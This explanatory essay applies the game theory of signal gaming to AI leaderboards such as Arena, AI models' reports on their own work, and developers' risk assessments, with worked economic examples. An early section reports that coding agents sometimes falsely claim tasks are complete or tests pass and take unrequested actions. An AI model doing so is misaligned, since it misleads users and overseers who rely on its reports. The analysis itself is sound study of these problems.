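# How far can a signal be gamed before people stop trusting it? Game theory, leaderboards, AI self-reports and risk assessments

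## What it means to game a signal that works only if it is trusted

In economics and game theory, a signal is a score, report or statement, such as a school grade or a credit rating, that people use to judge something they cannot see directly. The *sender* is whoever can influence the signal, and the *audience* is whoever uses it to decide what to do. To game a signal is to make it look better than the facts warrant. A sender can do this by lying, but also without saying anything false, by publishing only the favourable results or preparing only for the measurement.

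Gaming a signal works only while the audience believes the signal, but it also gives the audience a reason to stop believing it. An employer who learns that applicants buy their diplomas will ignore diplomas, and buying one then becomes a waste of money. The risk of losing trust keeps manipulation within limits in some settings but not in others, and economists have studied versions of this idea since at least the early 1980s. It now matters for artificial intelligence because outsiders learn much of what they know about AI systems from signals that somebody has an interest in improving.

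Leaderboards, which rank AI models by measured performance, are the most visible of these. The best known is Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Members of the public compare models' answers, and Arena ranks the models by their votes. In late November Arena (2026) listed 427 models on its text leaderboard, based on about 9.2 million votes. The senders are the developers, who can tune a model to what voters like. According to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), every major lab uses it. The audience includes companies choosing a model, and HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) gave their demand as one reason for Arena's rising valuation.

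A model's report on its own work is a signal too. When a coding agent reports that it has finished a job and that the tests pass, a user who does not check is relying on that report. False reports are common enough that Arena now ranks models on them. Its new alignment ranking covers unrequested actions, statements or facts credited to the wrong source, and false claims to have completed a task, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Calling a model a sender requires only that training rewards some reports more than others, and implies nothing about the model's motives.

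In a public risk assessment, a developer explains how dangerous a model might be and why its safeguards are sufficient. The developer is the main sender, though an outside assessor can also be one. The audience is regulators, customers and the general public, few of whom can repeat the tests.

### When talk is free

The simplest case in the theory is *cheap talk*, meaning messages that are free to send and that nobody can check when they arrive. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses the example of a job applicant, Sally, and a firm, Rayco. Rayco has a demanding job, which suits a person of high ability, and an undemanding one, which an able person would do badly out of boredom. Sally knows her ability, but Rayco initially thinks it is equally likely to be high or low. If Sally is happiest in the job that suits her, she tells Rayco the truth and Rayco believes her, because a lie would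 put her in the wrong job.

If the demanding job pays enough more, Sally wants it whatever her ability. Rayco revises its belief by Bayes' rule, comparing how often an able Sally would claim high ability with how often a less able one would. Both would claim it every time, so the claim doesn't change the odds and Rayco ignores it.

Game theorists call this outcome *babbling*, because the messages carry no information and everyone ignores them. It is an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies and beliefs in which no party gains by changing only its own strategy and everyone's beliefs match how the others behave. Sally gains nothing by choosing her words differently if Rayco isn't listening, and Rayco gains nothing by listening if her words are unrelated to her ability. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, even the one in which Sally has no reason to lie. Farrell and Rabin find babbling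 absurd in that case, because people who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

Most conflicts of interest are partial. Sally may want Rayco to think she is somewhat abler than she is, but not so able that she ends up in a job she cannot do. Precise claims still fail in that situation, because Sally can inflate hers by whatever amount Rayco will discount, but vague claims can survive. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that a sender like Sally conveys only which of several intervals the truth lies in. They also showed, under some further assumptions, that the audience learns less and does worse as the two parties' preferences move apart, provided the parties settle on the equilibrium with the most intervals. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel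 (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

A lecturer on MIT OpenCourseWare worked through the result with numbers. The truth, *t*, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The audience wants to choose a number equal to *t*, while the sender wants it to choose *t* + *b*, where *b* is a bias known to both. Full honesty fails at once, because a sender whom the audience took literally would report *t* + *b*. But suppose the sender says only "low" or "high", with a cut-off at *c*. On hearing "low" the audience picks the middle of the lower interval, *c*/2, and on hearing "high" it picks (1 + *c*)/2. A sender whose *t* falls exactly on the cut-off must find the two words equally good, so the number this sender would like best, *c* + *b*, has to lie halfway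 between the audience's two choices. That gives

*c* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, and the two words lead the audience to choose 0.15 and 0.65. A sender just below the cut-off does not exaggerate, because "high" would move the audience's choice too far above the one the sender wants. The word sent then explains 63 per cent of the variance in *t*, a common measure of how much an audience learns. With a bias of 0.2 it explains 27 per cent, and once the bias reaches 1/4 only babbling is possible.

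This is probably the optimistic case for AI signals. A developer would lose something if customers overrated its model so much that they used it where it fails. But it is hard to think of a leaderboard rank that a developer would consider too high, and a developer that doesn't fear being overrated is in the same position as the Sally who wants the better job regardless.

### How much lying an audience can tolerate

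A signal can be worth acting on even if it is sometimes false. In Farrell and Rabin's example, the employer Rayco gets a payoff of 1 if an able Sally takes the demanding job, 3 if a less able Sally takes the undemanding one, and 0 if she is mismatched. So Rayco offers her the demanding job only if it thinks the probability that she is able is at least 3/4, where the two jobs have equal expected payoffs.

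The general version needs three quantities. Let *m* be the prior probability that the state is good (the applicant is able, the model is safe, the task is done). Let *q* be the lowest belief at which the audience acts. Suppose that a good state always leads to a good report, and that a bad state leads to a false good report with frequency *r*. Then in a share *m* of all cases the report is good and true, and in a share (1 − *m*)*r* it is good and false. By Bayes' rule, the audience's belief after a good report is

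*m* / (*m* + (1 − *m*)*r*).

The audience acts as long as this is at least *q*. Solving for *r* gives the *tolerable lying rate*:

*r* ≤ (*m* / (1 − *m*)) × ((1 − *q*) / *q*).

For Rayco, *m* is 1/2 and *q* is 3/4, so the rate is 1 × 1/3, or one third. If there are six able and six less able applicants, two of the less able can lie. Rayco then hears eight claims of high ability, and six of them are true, which just meets the required 3/4.

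The ceiling depends a good deal on the stakes. A regulator who thinks nine models in ten are safe, but wants to be 99 per cent sure before approving one, can tolerate false assurances from only one unsafe model in eleven. If *m* already exceeds *q*, the audience would act without any report, so the formula gives a number above 1 and no amount of lying will change the audience's mind.

A signal at the ceiling is also worth nothing to its audience. Twelve honest applicants would bring Rayco 24. With two liars among them it gets 18, the same as it would get by ignoring all twelve and giving everybody the undemanding job. So continued trust is weak evidence that a signal helps its audience. The forum essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* discusses a case in nature with the same structure, a predatory firefly that copies the mating flash of its prey. The trick can last only while enough of the flashes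 come from real mates.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives an example in which the sender games the signal up to the limit. A prosecutor faces a judge who believes that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty and who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants the judge to believe that the defendant is guilty, so *m* is 0.3, *q* is 0.5 and the ceiling is 3/7. The prosecutor's best plan is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed it and still convicts 60 per cent of defendants, and half of those convicted are innocent. The law requires the prosecutor to report whatever the investigation finds, so the prosecutor never lies and games the signal only by choosing what to investigate.

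Without such an obligation, the ceiling doesn't restrain any sender, because it limits how often lies occur across many reports, while each sender chooses only one report. Suppose Rayco acted on every claim of high ability, trusting that no more than a third of the less able applicants lie. Each less able applicant would then get the better job by lying, so all of them would lie. Rayco's belief after hearing the claim would be back at 1/2, short of the 3/4 it needs, so it would stop acting on the claim. The parties can't settle at one third either, because a less able Sally who lies only some of the time must be indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and she is indifferent only if lying gains her nothing.

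In a single exchange where lying carries no penalty, then, a sender who always wants to be believed always says "good", and the audience ignores it. For the audience to believe the message, something must limit lying. One possible limit is the seller's interest in future sales. *The Economics of Trust and Reputation* (Cabral, 2005) shows that buyers who would never trust a seller in a one-off sale can do so when sales repeat and the seller cares enough about the later ones. Another is a penalty that grows with the misstatement, such as a fine or the risk of exposure, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) added to the cheap-talk model. The prosecutor's duty to report is a binding procedure, but real procedures are less binding. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) treats a report's credibility as the probability that it came from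 the official procedure rather than an interested party.

### What "bounded" can mean

People who say that gaming stays bounded may have any of three quantities in mind. The first is the size of the inflation, meaning the gap between the signal and what the facts warrant. The second is how much information an audience that understands the situation can still get from the signal. The third is the harm from misplaced reliance, meaning what the audience loses by acting on a wrong signal. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) separates lying, deception and damage along similar lines. Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the words mean and what the speaker believes, whether it deceives depends on the beliefs it produces in the audience, and whether it does damage depends on what the audience then decides.

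A signal can be heavily inflated without losing any information. If every developer's score runs 20 points too high, a reader who knows this can subtract 20 and recover the true score. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) presents a model with a similar equilibrium, on a scale with no upper end. The sender always overstates, and a sophisticated reader works out the exact truth. Credulous readers, who take the same message at face value, are deceived, so whether the gaming in that model is "bounded" depends on which readers one considers.

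A signal can also lose its information without deceiving anyone. Under babbling, the message carries no information and the audience ignores it. Sobel notes that a receiver who ignores a message cannot be deceived by it. The audience is still worse off than it could be, because it has lost a useful signal.

Even slight inflation can do a lot of harm when a decision depends on a threshold or a rank. On Arena's November list, only six rating points separated fifth place from tenth, at ratings above 1,500, so a slight boost could move a model past several rivals. In a risk assessment, mildly overstating one safeguard could tip the decision toward releasing a model. The harm would then depend on what the model did, and hardly at all on the size of the overstatement.

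Game theory offers three answers to whether gaming stays bounded. In the first, senders who will need the audience's trust again hold back now to protect their reputations. In the second, senders inflate the signal until inflating it further would hurt them more than it helps, and gaming settles at a level the audience expects and discounts. In the third, gamed reports become so common that the audience stops acting on any report, even an honest one, and trust breaks down, perhaps all at once.

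## The case that gaming restrains itself

A sender who will need the same audience again has a reason to be honest, even if no law or contract requires it. In *Persuasion for the Long Run*, Best and Quigley (2017) write, "The cost of being caught lying today is being ignored tomorrow." Sally, the job applicant, did not have this reason because she met Rayco only once. A developer that publishes benchmark scores with each new model returns to the same customers every few months. If they stop believing its scores, it loses the benefit of reporting true ones as well.

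### Friends and enemies

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied an audience that repeatedly takes advice from a sender whose motives it doesn't know. The sender may be a friend, who wants the audience to decide well and tells it the truth, or an enemy, who wants it to decide badly. The audience can judge which it is only by the sender's record. So an enemy has to give good advice for a while before the audience will act on its bad advice, and at some point the enemy gains more by misleading the audience than by keeping its trust.

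*An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016) uses a version simple enough to work through by hand. In each period the truth is 0 or 1, with equal probability. The sender sees it and announces 0 or 1, and the audience picks any number between 0 and 1, then learns the truth. The audience loses the square of the distance between its number and the truth. The sender is either a friend, who never says anything false, or an enemy, who gains whatever the audience loses. One false message therefore exposes an enemy. From then on the audience ignores the messages and picks 1/2, which gives the enemy 1/4 per period.

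Suppose there are two equally important periods and the audience initially thinks a friend and an enemy equally likely. An enemy who lies at once gains 0.437 in the first period and, once exposed, 0.250 in the second. An enemy who starts with the truth gains only 0.115 in the first period, but the audience's belief that it is a friend rises from 50 to 76 per cent, so a lie in the second period gains 0.572. Either way, the enemy gains 0.687 in total. In equilibrium the two totals must be equal, because otherwise every enemy would follow the better plan and the audience would adjust. They are equal if an enemy lies in the first period 68 per cent of the time.

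That isn't much restraint, and adding a third period lowers the figure only to 62 per cent. If the audience in the two-period game starts out 90 per cent sure that it is dealing with a friend, an enemy lies immediately, because even complete trust in the second period would be worth less than the chance to lie in the first.

Sobel's enemy is a hard case for self-restraint, though, because it values trust only for the chance to abuse it. As Ettinger and Jehiel point out, such a sender gains nothing by passing for honest permanently. The argument for self-restraint is much stronger for most sellers, who do gain from a lasting reputation for honesty. A developer with true scores, for example, earns money when people believe them.

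### What a lie has to be worth

Let *V* be what trust is worth to an honest sender in each period, and let *d* be the discount factor, which is the value to the sender today of a gain of 1 in the next period. Trust from the next period onwards is worth *dV* + *d*²*V* + *d*³*V* + …, which sums to *dV*/(1 − *d*).

Now suppose that a lie brings a one-off gain of *g*, that the audience detects it with probability *p*, and that after detecting it the audience never believes the sender again. The sender stays honest as long as the gain is smaller than the expected loss:

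*g* < *p* × *d* × *V* / (1 − *d*).

With *V* = 1, *d* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.5, the limit is 4.5. A lie would have to bring in as much as four and a half periods of honest business to be worth telling, and few exaggerations of a routine claim bring in that much. Even a sender that everybody knows is selfish will tell the truth on these terms, so the audience needn't think that it might be a friend.

The limit depends heavily on what the audience does after catching a lie. If customers return after five periods instead of never, it falls from 4.5 to about 1.8. It depends just as heavily on the chance of detection. With *p* = 0.1 the limit is 0.9, so a lie that brings in one period's worth of honest business is profitable. A sender who isn't caught faces the same choice in the next period, and lying is profitable again.

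### Lies that pass for mistakes

Detection is often this weak because honest senders also make mistakes. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to such cases. Its senders are company insiders and market gurus, who can make announcements about an asset and profit from the price movement. Their private information is imperfect, so an honest guru is sometimes wrong, and a wrong prediction no longer proves that a guru was lying. An opportunist can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes the resulting pattern as alternating investment and exploitation, in which the dishonest adviser sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to use it.

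Bayes' rule shows how slowly an audience should come to distrust a moderate liar. Suppose an honest sender's reports are false 10 per cent of the time and an opportunist's 20 per cent of the time. Each false report halves the odds that the sender is honest, and each true one multiplies them by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. An audience that is initially 90 per cent sure the sender is honest will still be 85 per cent sure after seeing two false reports in ten. After a hundred reports in the same proportion, it will be only 10 per cent sure, but a developer that publishes one risk assessment a quarter would take 25 years to issue that many. If the opportunist's reports were instead false 40 per cent of the time, the audience's confidence would fall from 90 to 29 per cent after ten reports, four of them false.

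A noisy record restrains mostly blatant gaming. When outsiders can't reproduce a benchmark score, the original may have come from a different prompt or grading script, and a developer that inflates its scores a little can always offer that explanation. Benabou and Laroque didn't think reputation was enough in their setting either, and concluded that where honesty is hard to verify, rules against trading by insiders may be needed to keep the information in prices reliable.

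### Spending a good reputation

A sender with a good reputation can also lie more and still be believed. In *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022) model how an institution that always wants the public to act would manage its reputation over time. In one example, a health agency wants people to take precautions whether or not the risk is high. The public thinks the agency may be of a type that mostly tells the truth and lies at a fixed, tolerable rate. An agency with a weak reputation chooses at random between telling the truth and giving a false warning, and it generally becomes less honest as its reputation improves. Once its reputation is very high, it always lies when the risk is low, and the public still follows its advice. Mathevet and colleagues mention Toyota's safety recalls and Volkswagen's emissions scandal as anecdotal evidence that firms take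 liberties when they are most popular. An earlier theorem by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, which they cite, implies that such a sender eventually loses its reputation, though a patient sender may collect most of its profits long before then.

Pei (2020), in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, asked how much a patient sender can get out of such a relationship at best. In his model lying is unpleasant for the sender, and only the sender knows how unpleasant. Persuading the audience is worth 1, and every sender's discomfort is worth less than that, so anyone would lie to an audience that took the message at face value. Take the prosecutor's numbers, with a good state 30 per cent of the time and an audience that acts if good is at least as likely as bad. An honest sender persuades the audience 30 per cent of the time. If *c* is the highest lying cost that the audience thinks possible,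 a sender who doesn't mind lying at all can earn up to

0.3 × (1 + *c* / (0.6 + 0.4*c*))

per period. For *c* = 0.5 this is 0.49. As *c* approaches 1 it approaches 0.6, the same as the prosecutor's conviction rate, even though no law obliges this sender to report anything. The audience's belief that the sender might have scruples does the work that the law did for the prosecutor. Pei's sender gets there by milking its reputation, rebuilding it with a stretch of truth and milking it again.

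In this case gaming stays within a limit, but at that limit, the tolerable lying rate, the audience gains nothing from listening. Lying at that rate is the sender's best equilibrium, and the audience does better in others. Two further results suggest that the sender can't always reach it. Pei found that when the audience thinks the sender may be a type that never finds lying worthwhile, an unscrupulous sender can have less room to lie if that type is very scrupulous. Ko found that when an audience may become suspicious and decide that a sender's reports are worthless, the sender sometimes does better in the long run by disclosing everything than by reporting selectively, which would be best in a single exchange.

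### Why a rough summary can beat a full record

Best and Quigley show why publishing every result and letting the audience judge, the obvious response if noise protects liars, can work less well than hoped. In their example, a seller offers one item to a new customer each period. A third of the items are good and worth 3 to the customer, and the rest are bad and worth 1. The price is 2, and the seller gains 1 from any sale. Customers buy if the item is at least as likely to be good as bad, so the tolerable lying rate is one half, meaning the seller can call up to half of the bad items good and customers will still buy.

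After a sale, the customer posts a public review, which matches the true quality with probability *p*. Customers punish a bad review by ignoring the seller for a while. To deter lying, this punishment must reduce the seller's payoff by 1/*p*, because a lie gains 1 and draws a bad review with probability *p*. If reviews are always right, an honest seller never gets a bad review. Customers would tolerate quite a lot of lying, but a dishonest seller gains nothing on average because the lost trust cancels out the gains from lying.

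Real reviews are sometimes wrong, and then customers punish honest sellers too. An honest seller's average income falls from 1/3 to (2*p* − 1)/(3*p*). If reviews are right 90 per cent of the time, the seller loses a ninth of its income. If they are right 60 per cent of the time, it loses two-thirds. Customers can't be more lenient, because a milder punishment would make lying profitable.

Best and Quigley's remedy is for a platform to collect the reviews and show customers only a rating, good or bad. A good rating lasts for a long run of reviews, after which the platform counts the bad ones. If there are too many, the rating turns bad for a fixed time and customers ignore the seller. Customers don't know when the next count is due.

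Averaging over many reviews removes most of the noise. Suppose that a platform counts a seller's bad reviews after 1,000 reviews, that reviews are right 90 per cent of the time, and that 130 bad ones are too many. An honest seller expects about 100 and will reach 130 roughly once in a thousand counts. A seller who passes off bad items as good in half of its sales expects 500. A seller can therefore get away with only a few dozen lies per thousand sales.

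The same test wouldn't work if customers ran it themselves from a full public record. Near the end of a count, a seller with few bad reviews can lie without failing the test, so they will recommend anything. Customers who could see this would ignore the recommendation, and the scheme would break down. Customers who see only the rating have to rely on the seller's average honesty, which is high enough for them to act on the recommendation.

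The same device can also protect a liar. With a laxer threshold, it supports any lying rate up to one half, the most that customers will tolerate, so whoever sets the threshold decides how much the customers benefit. The published version, *Persuasion for the long run*, claims more generally that coarse summaries can support, without loss, any equilibrium that the sender prefers to one-off cheap talk. This includes both honest reporting and the prosecutor's selective reporting.

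Some evidence from finance suggests that summaries help. In 2002 a self-regulating body for American securities dealers made brokerages disclose the overall distribution of their recommendations. "Buy" recommendations fell from 60 to 42 per cent of the total, and prices began to respond more strongly to those recommendations. Best and Quigley consider this broadly consistent with their model, although a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the change the rule caused.

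### What the argument depends on

The honesty condition assumes that a sender who loses its good name can't get another. If a new name costs *F*, and audiences trust newcomers as readily as anyone else, then a sender caught lying loses at most *F*, however valuable its old name was. With *F* = 2 and *p* = 0.5, the gain above which lying is profitable drops from 4.5 to 1. Audiences can protect themselves by distrusting newcomers, but this also penalizes honest ones.

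This restraint also requires the truth to come out reasonably soon. If a lie comes to light ten periods later than in the basic case, the limit falls from 4.5 to about 1.6, because the sender discounts later losses. Pei cites a result by Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos that if the audience never learns how past claims turned out, a long relationship is equivalent to a single exchange in which the sender can burn a limited amount of money to influence what the audience believes.

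Risk assessments come close to this. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a disaster at one in a thousand when it is really one in fifty. In 98 cases out of 100 there is no disaster, and the false assessment looks as good as a true one. Even if the public took any disaster as proof of a lie, *p* would be only 0.02 and the limit 0.18. Reputation can do little to restrain gaming here unless someone checks the reasoning and the tests directly.

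The limit also depends on the weight *d* that the sender gives to the future, falling from 4.5 at *d* = 0.9 to 0.5 at *d* = 0.5. Gelsomini's *Public Disclosure by ‘Small’ Traders* found a similar threshold for investors who disclose their trades. If an investor cares little about future profits, the market ignores the disclosures, because the investor would mislead it whenever the disclosures moved the price. A known end date is worse still. A selfish sender lies in the last period, so the audience won't listen then. That leaves no trust to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. But an audience that thinks it may be dealing with Sobel's friend has a reason to listen even in the last period.

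But caring more about the future doesn't always make a sender more honest. Morris studied an adviser who shares the audience's goals but whom the audience suspects of bias. For example, a regulator might suspect an outside assessor of favouring developers. Biased assessors say "safe" more often, so saying it makes an assessor look more biased, even if the model turns out to be safe. An honest assessor who cares enough about whether its later advice will be trusted will therefore be tempted to call safe models dangerous. If that concern is strong enough, the assessor's reports convey no information in equilibrium.

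### Trust has to start somewhere

Even a patient sender with a lasting name and a checkable record may have no trust to protect, because repeating the game doesn't remove the babbling equilibrium, in which *V* is zero and the sender gains nothing from honesty. Sobel avoided this equilibrium by assuming that friends always tell the truth, so messages carry some information as long as the sender may be a friend. If friends can also choose what to say, as in Morris's model, babbling is always possible.

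In *A Reputation for Honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020) found a related trap in a market where some firms never break their word. In each period a firm announces whether it will supply high or low quality, and customers can see whether it kept its earlier promises. If customers take a promise of high quality as a sign of dishonesty, an honest firm promises low quality, delivers it and sells nothing. Since no firm promises high quality, customers never see a kept promise that would disprove their suspicion.

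A little uncertainty about what the firm can do removes the trap. If there is a small chance in each period that the firm can supply only high quality, an honest firm must sometimes promise it. Customers who doubt the promise then see the firm keep it, so they can be wrong only a limited number of times. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, in every equilibrium, a sufficiently patient firm gets close to the full value of being trusted. In their example, that value is 0.5 per period if production is cheap half the time. If there is a 1 per cent chance that only high quality is possible and a 1 per cent chance that only low quality is, a very patient firm gets at least 0.46.

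The result extends to firms that describe the quality of something they have already made, which is closer to what a developer does when it publishes a score. It still holds only if customers believe that some firms would never lie, and find out afterwards whether the firm told the truth.

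## The case that gaming settles and is discounted

Reputation restrains a sender only if the audience can later find out that the sender misled it. But even an audience that can't find out can protect itself by assuming that every sender exaggerates and discounting every report by the usual amount. Senders then keep exaggerating, because an honest report would be discounted just as much, and gaming settles at a steady level.

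### Effort that fools nobody

Economists use the term *signal jamming* for hidden effort to change a result that others will learn from. *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986) applies the idea to a firm that wants to drive a new competitor out of its market. The newcomer doesn't know how profitable it will be in the long run, so it judges by its current profit. The established firm can lower that profit, for example by quietly cutting its own prices. A newcomer that expects this will read less into a poor first year. The established firm still has to cut prices, because otherwise the newcomer would mistake an ordinary year for an excellent one and stay.

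Bengt Holmström's model of career concerns, from a 1982 essay republished in a journal in 1999, has the same logic, but with the signal pushed upwards. A worker's results depend on ability, effort and luck, and employers base the next wage on the ability they infer. If they expect effort to add 2 to everyone's results, they treat a result of 12 as 10. They treat a worker who slackens and produces 10 as an 8, so everyone keeps up the effort and nobody looks more able for it. This works even if workers don't know their own ability, and a developer can likewise prepare for a benchmark without knowing how good its model is. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some mathematical errors in the 1999 version, but the results stay qualitatively the same.

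In Holmström's model, the pressure to impress fades as employers learn. If ability and luck at first contribute equally to the variation in results, employers give the first result a weight of 1/2 when they update their estimate of ability, the second 1/3 and the third 1/4. The pressure doesn't fade if ability keeps changing, because old results become out of date. AI developers are probably in this position, since people have to judge the quality of each new model afresh.

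Unlike Holmström's workers, whose extra effort at least produces something, the managers in Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) destroy value. They raise this year's earnings by giving up investments that outsiders can't see, such as looking after clients well or keeping prices low to win market share. In effect, the firm borrows from next year's earnings at a high interest rate, which rises the more it borrows.

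Suppose a manager owns the firm's shares and plans to sell a tenth of them this year. The discount rate is 10 per cent. For every extra dollar of earnings, investors raise their forecast for each future year by 50 cents, which adds $5 to the value of the firm. An extra dollar now therefore brings the manager the dollar itself, paid out as a dividend, and another 50 cents from the sale. The cost falls next year on the nine-tenths of the shares that the manager keeps. The manager goes on borrowing until the last dollar costs the firm

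1.50 × 1.10 / 0.90 = $1.83

next year. An owner who never sold would stop at $1.10. The manager is therefore turning down investments with returns of up to 83 per cent, although anything above 10 per cent would be worth making.

Investors in Stein's model know all this and subtract the right amount, so the share price is correct. Managers inflate earnings anyway. Stein rejects the argument that "since managers can't systematically fool the market, they won't bother trying", and compares their situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Any manager could gain by inflating earnings if investors trusted the figures, but because investors expect inflation, they would undervalue the firm of a manager who reported honestly.

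People also inflate a signal more when their audience watches it more closely. Investors learn little from the current earnings of a biotechnology start-up whose product doesn't exist yet, so its managers have little reason to inflate them. A money manager told Stein that analysts of such firms joke that they don't worry about current earnings until they turn positive. By the same reasoning, developers would put most of their gaming effort into the benchmarks that customers take most seriously.

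Outsiders will have trouble measuring the waste, because share prices tend to rise when firms announce new investments, even if managers are holding back. Stein points out that if managers approve only projects with very high returns, every announcement is good news, and the more they hold back, the better the news is. The economist Michael Jensen took the price rises as a sign that managers have no reason to hold back. Stein's own evidence is a single company, the semiconductor maker Analog Devices, which financed small technology firms through a subsidiary. Until 1985, Analog's reported earnings left out those firms' running losses. Then accounting rules changed to include them, and the subsidiary's investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while Analog's in-house research spending kept growing. That fits the model, though the cut could have had other causes.

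### When every lie has a price

Signal jamming concerns effort, whereas Kartik studied plain statements that make the sender lose more the further they are from the truth. The loss can come from a fine, exposure, the work of falsifying records or a dislike of lying. His main result, which he calls inflated language, is that almost every sender claims to be better than it is and the audience discounts the claims.

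Adding a lying cost changes the result of the earlier cheap-talk example, in which the truth was anywhere between 0 and 1 and a bias of 0.25 left only babbling. Suppose a lie costs the sender *k* times the square of its size, with *k* = 1. A sender at the bottom of the scale tells the truth, because there is nobody below to be mistaken for. Senders further up have to exaggerate to stand out from those just below them. The exaggeration grows towards 0.25/*k*, where a slightly bigger lie would cost as much as it gains. A sender with a true value of 0.5 claims 0.74. If it claimed 0.5, the audience would take its true value to be 0.28.

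Below the maximum claim of 1, each claim still corresponds to one true value, so an audience that understands the situation can work back to the truth. But in the equilibrium that Kartik studies, all senders with true values above about 0.66 claim exactly 1. The audience can't tell them apart, so it picks the middle of their range, 0.83. Percentage scores also have a maximum, so inflation does the most damage to comparisons among the best models.

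Even so, the claims explain 96 per cent of the variance in the truth, compared with none when there is no lying cost. If the lying cost is a tenth as large, the audience can tell apart only senders whose true value is below about 0.12, and the claims explain 33 per cent of the variance. In a laboratory experiment on communication, de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) found that a model with Kartik's lying costs fitted their data best.

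Kartik's example of inflated language is stock analysts whose employer also does business with the company they are rating. They exaggerate less when their pay depends more on accuracy, because that raises their lying cost. A developer that publishes benchmark scores would face a similar cost if there were a real chance of somebody rerunning the test and a penalty that grew with the discrepancy.

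### When some senders game better than others

So far the audience has been able to subtract the right amount because all senders with the same true quality inflate equally. In practice, one developer may have a large team tuning its models to a benchmark, while another has a small team or more scruples. A high score could then mean that the model is good or that its developer is good at gaming the benchmark.

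Frankel and Kartik (2019) analysed this situation in *Muddled Information*. Their senders differ in what they would do if nobody were judging them, which corresponds here to quality, and in gaming ability, which is how easily they can improve on that behaviour. They found that as the stakes rise, the signal reveals more about gaming ability and less about quality.

A linear version, of the kind they set out in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), makes it possible to follow the effect in numbers. Let *h* be a sender's quality and *g* its gaming ability. The two are independent, each has a variance of 1, and *g* averages 1. The audience estimates quality by giving the score a weight *b* and subtracting a constant for the usual inflation. A sender gains *s* × *g* from each unit by which the estimate rises, where *s* is the stakes, and pays half the square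 of its inflation. An extra unit of inflation raises the estimate by *b*, so the sender inflates until the marginal cost, which equals the inflation itself, reaches *g* × *s* × *b*. The score is therefore

score = *h* + *g* × *s* × *b*.

The variance of this score is 1 + *s*²*b*², of which only 1 comes from quality. The best weight for the audience is the covariance of quality and score divided by the variance of the score, or 1/(1 + *s*²*b*²). In equilibrium this has to be the same *b* to which the senders are responding, so

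*b* + *s*²*b*³ = 1.

In this example *b* is also the share of the variance in quality that the score explains, so *b* measures both how much the audience trusts the score and how much it learns from it. Average inflation is *s* × *b*.

| Stakes (*s*) | Weight on the score (*b*) | Variance in quality explained | Average inflation | Average cost of gaming per sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
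| 10 | 0.2 | 20% | 2 | 4 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 10% | 3 | 9 |

From the first row to the last, the stakes rise fifteenfold, but average inflation only triples. Inflation grows this slowly only because the audience gives the score less weight as the stakes rise. If the audience still gave the score a weight of 0.5 at stakes of 30, average inflation would be 15. Someone who measured only inflation might therefore wrongly conclude that gaming was under control.

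Inflation also has no ceiling. At high stakes it grows roughly with the cube root of *s*, so multiplying the stakes by eight doubles it. With stakes of about 1,000, average inflation is close to 10 and the score explains 1 per cent of the variance in quality. As the stakes rise, senders keep putting more resources into gaming, even though their audience gives the score very little weight.

The audience's estimates are right on average at every level of stakes, but they can be wrong for individual senders. Suppose the stakes are 2 and there are two developers. One has a model 2 points better than average and no gaming ability, and the other has an average model and a gaming ability of 2. Both score 2 points above the average quality. The audience subtracts 1 for the usual inflation, halves the rest and estimates that both models are half a point better than average. It underrates the better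 model by 1.5 points and overrates the average one by 0.5.

If every sender had a gaming ability of exactly 1, the audience could subtract a constant from the score without losing any information. It would then put full weight on the score, so inflation would equal the stakes. At stakes of 30, inflation would be 30, ten times the figure in the table, but the audience would still have perfect information. A score becomes less informative as inflation varies more between senders of equal quality.

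### More readers can mean worse information

In Frankel and Kartik's model, showing a signal to more observers can make it less useful to the existing ones. Suppose only lenders use a credit score, and the stakes for borrowers are 2. Then employers and landlords start to use it too, and the stakes rise to 10. The lenders' decisions matter to borrowers as much as before, but the score now explains 20 per cent of the variance in creditworthiness, down from 50. New users have no reason to take this loss into account, and nobody compensates the lenders for it.

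The same could happen to a leaderboard that starts out as a tool for researchers and later influences customers and investors. Each new group of readers makes a high rank more valuable, and competition between developers for the top places may make it more valuable still.

But more gaming doesn't always make a signal less informative. Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, studied a standardized test in Brazil that similar students took either as a low-stakes school assessment or as a high-stakes entrance exam for the country's top universities. The gap in scores between richer and poorer students was wider on the high-stakes exam, which is consistent with richer students preparing for it. Yet the high-stakes scores better predicted how students would do at university. A likely reason is that whatever helps a student prepare for an exam also helps at university.

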